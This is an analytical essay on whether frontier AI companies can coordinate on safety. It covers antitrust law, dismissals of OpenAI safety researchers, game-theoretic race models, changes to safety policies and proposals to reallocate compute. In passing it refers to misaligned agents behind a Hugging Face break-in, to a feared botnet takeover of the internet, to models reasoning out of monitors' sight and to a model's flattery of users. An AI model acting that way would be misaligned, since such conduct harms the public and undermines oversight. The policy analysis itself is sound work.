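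That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the large developers set up in 2023, gives them a more regular way to share. Felstead lists its 2025 members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out Elon Musk's AI company and all Chinese developers. The forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats and worrying new capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public, so it is unclear how often members exchange important warnings.

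A more ambitious effort became public in October 2026. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was working with people at other companies on shared commitments to keep models easy to monitor, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. He was discussing the work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. Without such commitments, a company could fall behind if it avoided a new design that made models stronger or cheaper but let them do more of their reasoning where people can't read it, which would make bad behavior harder to catch.

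Commitments like these require much more than publishing a paper. To make them precise, companies would probably have to discuss designs they are still developing, which they normally keep secret. They would also be agreeing with competitors not to build certain products, which competition law may forbid.

### How competition law limits joint safety work

American antitrust law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by their actual effect on competition, a test called the "rule of reason".

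A company that publishes a paper acts alone, so it runs little antitrust risk. The risk is greater when competitors privately exchange their plans, and greater still when they agree to build or release less. Companies therefore have a legal reason to publish research rather than share it privately, even when a private warning would be safer.

A concern for safety isn't necessarily a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

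Antitrust became a much more urgent problem for AI companies on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the leading developers to slow down. He asked the government to mediate their discussions, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favorably.

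Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say that the four leaders' public exchange was part of an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They cite a July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. In it, senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

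The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement. That could be difficult if most of their evidence is an essay and some public replies to it, because businesses often respond to each other's announcements without making a deal.

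The lawsuit is about slowing down, not sharing research, but it could make company lawyers more nervous about both. Felstead had warned in 2025 that the mere possibility of antitrust action could deter joint safety work, even if the fear was unfounded. Anthropic had asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

Altman seems right about most safety research. Companies don't need a waiver to publish their methods or to test each other's public models. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about a joint slowdown, where the legal risk is real.

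The companies' request for an antitrust exemption found little support in Washington. Some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

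Antitrust experts were also against a formal exemption, though most wanted the government to give companies guidance. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes seven of their answers anonymously. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others expected Congress to write a poor law or one that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change or withdraw their guidance. Another thought a technical standards organization could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Only one was open to an exemption, and would also have accepted guidance.

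Seven anonymous answers are a small sample, but the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller agrees with part of them. He argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies that have described a joint plan whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can give similar advice. A prompt answer would help companies that want to exchange safety methods. But such a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would not have protected the four companies from September's lawsuit. Under a 1984 law, companies that register a joint research project generally risk paying only the actual damages if they lose a lawsuit over it, instead of three times as much.

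Companies currently have less official guidance than they used to, because the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. The agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers who talk to outsiders must also follow their employer's confidentiality rules. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni and two colleagues on its safety staff, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. Some press reports suggested that material had gone to an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

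OpenAI has not publicly explained what each of the fired researchers did. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face break-in, and it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

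The three employees gave their side in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they made public on October 8. Each described a different situation.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations during the work, and he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

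Balesni's work on keeping models easy to monitor required him to talk to other companies. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. By her account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes, and no outside group was involved.

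All three deny leaking information to a news site that published an article about OpenAI's supposed new, harder-to-monitor model designs. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

These accounts don't show whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private or confidential information, and the former employees have an obvious interest in defending themselves. But they are right in their letter that staff who don't know which conversations with outsiders are allowed will probably have fewer of them, including some that would have made models safer. This is true even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals. The former employees ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside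 safety organizations. That would take the company very little effort, and clear rules would also make it easier to discipline people who break them.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside assessors could see. In November OpenAI named METR one of four outside groups that would assess its systems from inside the company. The access appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

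## Does competition push companies to spend less on safety?

Competition probably pushes AI companies to spend less on preventing catastrophes, because a company that slows down to be careful falls behind while its rivals share the benefit. It can also push them to spend more on preventing everyday faults that customers notice. Nobody can test either claim directly, because no company has published several years of figures for its safety spending. The evidence comes from economic models, an experiment in which people played a racing game, and changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have made to their safety policies.

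### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from leading the market, and each chooses either high or low safety. (The numbers are invented.) If both choose high safety, each wins half the time, and there is a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the prize. If both choose low safety, each still wins half the time, but the risk is 40 percent. If only one chooses low safety, it moves faster and wins 80 percent of the time, and the risk is 30 percent.

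A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, times 100. When both companies choose high safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45.

| Company's payoff | Rival chooses high safety | Rival chooses low safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses high safety | 45 | 14 |
| Company chooses low safety | 56 | 30 |

Each company has a higher expected payoff from low safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose low safety and expect 30 each, although they would expect 45 each if both chose high safety. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

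But a company might lose more than the prize in a catastrophe. If each company also loses 100, for instance because the catastrophe destroys its existing business, every payoff falls by 100 times the probability of a catastrophe.

| Company's payoff | Rival chooses high safety | Rival chooses low safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses high safety | 35 | −16 |
| Company chooses low safety | 26 | −10 |

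High safety is now the better choice if the rival also chooses it. If the rival chooses low safety, low safety is still better, because −10 is a smaller loss than −16. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a deer only if they work together. Both would rather hunt the deer, but a hunter who doubts the other will help goes after a rabbit instead.

In this example, a company should choose high safety if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If each company lost 60 instead of 100 in a catastrophe, that threshold would rise to about 91 percent. With a loss below 55, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and with a loss above 160, high safety is best even if the rival chooses low safety.

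Promises alone can't create this trust. Even a company that plans to choose low safety has a reason to promise high safety, because it does better if its rival chooses high safety (26 instead of −10). An outside assessor who can see what a rival is doing would give a company much better grounds for trust.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". An executive risks little by favoring a pause that nobody thinks will happen, but these are the answers one would expect from players in a stag hunt.

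*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, applies the same reasoning to whether anyone should build superintelligence. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the harm from a disaster that ends human control of the future. If everyone else holds back, building it alone is a mistake once the risk of disaster exceeds

W / (W + D)

If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, a risk that Amodei and Elon Musk have both said is realistic. Above the threshold, an agreement not to build can last without penalties for breaking it, though each side still has to be sure that the other will keep to it.

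One reader objected that the people making these decisions may value winning much more than this suggests. If superintelligence comes soon, a chief executive could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way has a larger *W*, and may keep racing at a risk most other people would find intolerable.

People may also respond to risk less carefully than these calculations assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found no significant difference in how often its 338 participants chose safety when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer choices at the higher risk. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their first predictions had failed, so it needs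 to be tested in another experiment.

### More rivals, closer rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which teams gain speed by cutting safety. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

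The teams also dislike losing to each other. This enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, a small cut in safety brings a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly higher risk of disaster. For *n* teams, the two balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take no risk at all.

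Knowing more about skill makes this race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skills. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for verification, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about each other's skill but not about how careful the others are being. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't reward a rival for being careful or respond if the rival stops being careful.

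*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses spending more directly, because the companies in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

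Dziuda explains in an article by her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Similarly, in the invented game above, the companies expect to lose 10 each when both choose low safety, but a company that became careful on its own would expect to lose 16.

Competitive pressure could explain why some executives call for regulation of a technology they are spending billions on. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to cut back on safety. It could also keep out new competitors, which was the Trump administration's complaint about the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The same executive may want both effects.

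In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. Extra resources raise the risk of catastrophe when there are many companies and lower it when there are few, because a few companies can then do more safety work while still racing. A limit on every company's chips could therefore raise the risk in a market with only a few developers.

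### Can rivals hold each other back?

Real companies can watch each other and change course, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company develops capabilities beyond what that knowledge can make safe, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed, or limit their pace so that capability never gets ahead of safety knowledge.

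Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how dangerous it would be to race:

| Danger from racing | Stable outcomes when the companies start level |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
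| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of the circumstances |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes it easier for companies to hold back, because they give up less speed by keeping pace with safety. But the model assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever companies do, so it can't show whether competition would lead them to fund less of the research they all depend on.

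Between the two limits, the companies are again in something like a stag hunt, and secrecy makes it harder for them to cooperate. Suppose each learns about the other's new models only after six months, and safety progresses at half of full development speed. A company that secretly switched to full speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay. The evaluators would need permission to tell outsiders what they see, which Anthropic limited when it redacted parts of METR's November report.

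In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that are unsure whether a rival would ever stop racing. If the companies trust each other too little, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. As monitoring improves, outcomes can get worse before they get better, because a company that expects to see its rival stop may wait for that instead of stopping first.

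### How much of the race is about winning?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why companies might go too fast. A company that speeds up improves its chance of becoming the market leader without making the prize for leading any bigger. It also adds to a risk that all the companies share, but counts only the danger to itself. With three equal companies, each counts a third of the risk its own research adds to the industry.

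Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies that each use half of their compute for capability research get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule, chosen to maximize their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months.

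| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the risk its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| One company follows the common rule alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. It closes only 39 percent of the original gap if each company already counts all the risk it adds, because the contest and the uncounted risk make each other worse. Averaged over the two orders in which these problems can be fixed, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap. That average falls to 44 percent when Gan lowers the risk from racing to 25 percent, so it isn't clear that the desire to win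 is always the larger problem.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would use half their compute for capability research. The payoffs also leave out the money companies earn from customers during the race and the benefits of better AI to everyone else, which helps explain why the common rule nearly stops capability research.

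The fourth row of the table is the most useful for judging a single company's promises. One company's restraint cuts the risk from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. That is a modest gain for a company that has almost given up competing. UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of the earlier model suggests that rivals should slow down when one company makes a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up.

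Better safety research can also encourage companies to race. If it became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their old pace, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing companies would respond by moving faster, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh found instead that faster safety progress favors holding back. The results differ because companies in their model face no risk as long as capabilities stay behind safety. Gan's companies always face some risk, so safer technology makes it less dangerous for them to hurry.

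Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win. In practice, companies publish late and keep a lot secret. The model also doesn't account for foreign developers using the published findings.

### When customers pay for safety

Competition looks better for safety when unsafe AI costs the businesses that use it money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies competing businesses that buy access to the same language model. In one example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot, and it gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for extra safety training.

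A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from the other agencies. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, each agency invests more in safety than would maximize the agencies' joint profits. But adding competitors doesn't always increase safety spending, because it also lowers each agency's profits, and Tsoy finds that this can reduce how much each one invests.

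The model's developer may invest too little in safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that better safety training would cost the developer 10 and save each of five customers 4, or 20 in total. If the developer can recover only 40 percent of that saving through higher fees, it earns 8 and loses 2 overall, so it doesn't do the training. Each customer could pay 2.5 toward the training and still gain, but separate negotiations over fees don't produce that deal. A minimum safety standard or a subsidy could solve the problem, although Tsoy warns that a very strict standard might drive the developer out of the market.

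Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that become less common with more safety training, such as abusive language or unqualified advice. It deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid losing customers, but it has little reason to pay to reduce the risk of a disaster that would mostly harm people with no connection to the agency. Customers also have to recognize a fault before they will pay to remove it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, the model's flattery probably improved its results with users.

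A company under competitive pressure might spend more on making its model reliable and less on fundamental safety research, without reducing its total safety spending.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies' safety policies now take rivals' actions into account. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

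*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI's promise to acknowledge any change is valuable because outsiders would know that it had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If a rival's model already helps people build weapons, a second model with the same flaw may add much less danger, so the condition is easiest to meet when a rival has been most careless. "More protective" presumably means more protective than the rival, so OpenAI could still be less protective than it was before.

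In principle, a clause like this could also discourage rivals from cutting safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies, both companies hold back only because each knows the other will race if it doesn't. But OpenAI said only that it "may" respond, and a rival that is already cutting safety might not care. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it said so little about the level of assurance OpenAI would require.

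Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a commitment to pause. The policy, first published in September 2023, set stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

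Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) says the company will publish a risk report every three to six months. Under the new policy, Anthropic explains its risks more often but no longer has to stop automatically when its safeguards fall behind. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

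Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for narrowing its safety pledge. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

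Earlier versions of the policy had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the change was less surprising to anyone who had read them closely. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The author conceded that it had been easy to think the commitments were binding.

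Anthropic's argument is more convincing as an account of its incentives than as a claim that pausing would make the world less safe. In the invented game, one careful company lowers the risk from 40 to 30 percent even if its rival stays careless, and in Gan's scenario one company's restraint also helps. A pause would make the world less safe only if it stopped the company from doing something valuable, such as studying frontier models or persuading governments to act. Anthropic believes this is true in its own case, and it may be right, but any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals could use the same argument to justify not pausing.

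These revisions are good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise. They are weaker evidence about spending, since neither company announced a cut in its safety budget. Competition also doesn't determine every decision. OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 even though Anthropic was not slowing down. In September, Amodei called for a joint slowdown, although Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone. He could consistently prefer a rule for everyone over a promise that bound only Anthropic.

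### Is there a race to the top?

Anthropic has long hoped that competition will instead raise safety standards, which it calls a "race to the top". If one company adopts a good safety practice, its rivals may copy it to avoid looking careless to customers, governments and the researchers they want to hire. If this happens, a careful company could do more good inside the industry than outside it.

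The timing partly supports this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. In all three documents, the company decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they would require.

But companies can adopt similar policies without copying each other. Shaya Zarkesh and others have criticized the race-to-the-top claim. One alternative explanation is that the companies all faced similar regulation. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A company preparing for these summits had a reason to write such a policy even without Anthropic's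 example.

OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When several companies publish similar documents because the same laws apply to them, the similarity is weak evidence that one company's example inspired the others.

Both explanations can be partly true. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced legislators, who then required its rivals to do something similar. That influence would be real but would depend on governments, so a company that opposed regulation while claiming to lead a race to the top would undermine the way its example spread.

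A better test would look at safety measures that no government had asked for. If one company introduced an expensive measure and its rivals soon adopted it, including rivals under different laws, the case for a race to the top would be much stronger. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that the companies were all responding to the same accident or customer demands.

Anthropic's promise to pause comes close to such a test, and Anthropic gave it up while complaining that its competitors were pressing ahead. The promise was probably the most expensive part of the policy to honor. Publishing a framework costs a company much less and can even help it win customers, which likely helps explain why this part spread more easily.

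Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The audits could still make development safer, but in Gan's model each company would have almost as much to gain from speeding up as it did before the accord.

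## If safety research is to get more compute, who should give it up?

A company like Anthropic, which uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers, should probably take extra compute for safety research from capability research. A company that uses nearly half of its compute to serve customers may do better to take it from that share. Taking chips from customers reduces revenue and makes the service slower or less available, but it doesn't delay new models. Taking them from capability research delays stronger models, which also gives safety researchers more time to prepare.

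### Proposals to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing capability research. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

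His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He is asking mainly for time, but researchers would need chips to use it well.

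In a second essay on November 30, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

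Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses. The group had already suggested specific shares of compute in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that the US government set minimums, such as 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research and everything else. The company in Gan's model starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Under these minimums, its capability research would lose at least 45 percentage points, with 20 going to safety and 25 to customers.

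To avoid disputes about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. A company would then gain little by passing off capability research as safety research, because its rivals could read it. But it also couldn't keep to itself any capability advances that came from its real safety research.

Lifland and colleagues consider a ceiling on risk the best rule in principle. For example, outside assessors could require that a company's work carry less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each month. A company that stayed at 1 percent for 18 months would still run a total risk of about 17 percent (1 − 0.99^18). The assessments would also be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them more easily than a rule about compute.

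Dean and Larsen, from the same group, made a milder proposal in November. In their example, capability research keeps about 20 percent of compute, and most of the freed chips go to serving customers, which earns money without directly making the next model stronger. The share for other research, which includes safety, rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

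All these shares depend on auditing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes audited reports of compute use as the first step toward a slowdown.

### Limits based on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting the models instead of the compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

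Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, such as finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

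OpenAI may not have long to prepare. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models would take about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but about seven weeks at the new one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company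 that reached the limit could therefore move its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and safety research might get none of them.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a page equally well, but one company's software splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, the second model's loss per token will be 23 percent lower. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

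Companies could also game a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z, yet it would predict ordinary text badly. They think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. It seems most useful as a warning that a company is about to enter unfamiliar territory, but it doesn't settle who should give up compute.

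### How Gan's model works

Gan addresses this question with a model that covers the same period as the racing scenario, which ends when AI surpasses the top human experts. At the starting compute shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, reaching that point takes 18 months. In the model, a regulator looks for the division of compute that minimizes the chance of a catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can take only a limited amount of service away from customers, and can delay each level of capability by at most 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

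Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 during this period. Its pace is

pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

where *x* is the share of compute used for capability research, *K* is the company's total compute, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*. Stronger models help researchers more, so φ rises tenfold by the end.

Because of the square root, halving capability research's share cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71 percent, at any given date and level of capability. With constant compute, the 18 months would become 25.5. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so the slower company has many more chips for the later stages and finishes in 22.1 months, only about four months later than it would have without the cut.

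Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers all later risk:

risk per month = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

The term *h* is the risk of keeping a model of that capability for another month, during which someone may misuse it or it may act against its developers' intentions. The term *k* is the risk of each step to a stronger model, which doesn't depend on how long the step takes. Slower research means more months of exposure at each level, but also more time to learn before reaching the next.

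At the starting allocation, half of a company's learning comes from studying the models it has released, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If the share stays at 5 percent, the knowledge gained over 18 months cuts the monthly risk to about 21 percent of what it would be without that knowledge, compared with about 12 percent if the share is 14.8 percent.

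### When should customers pay?

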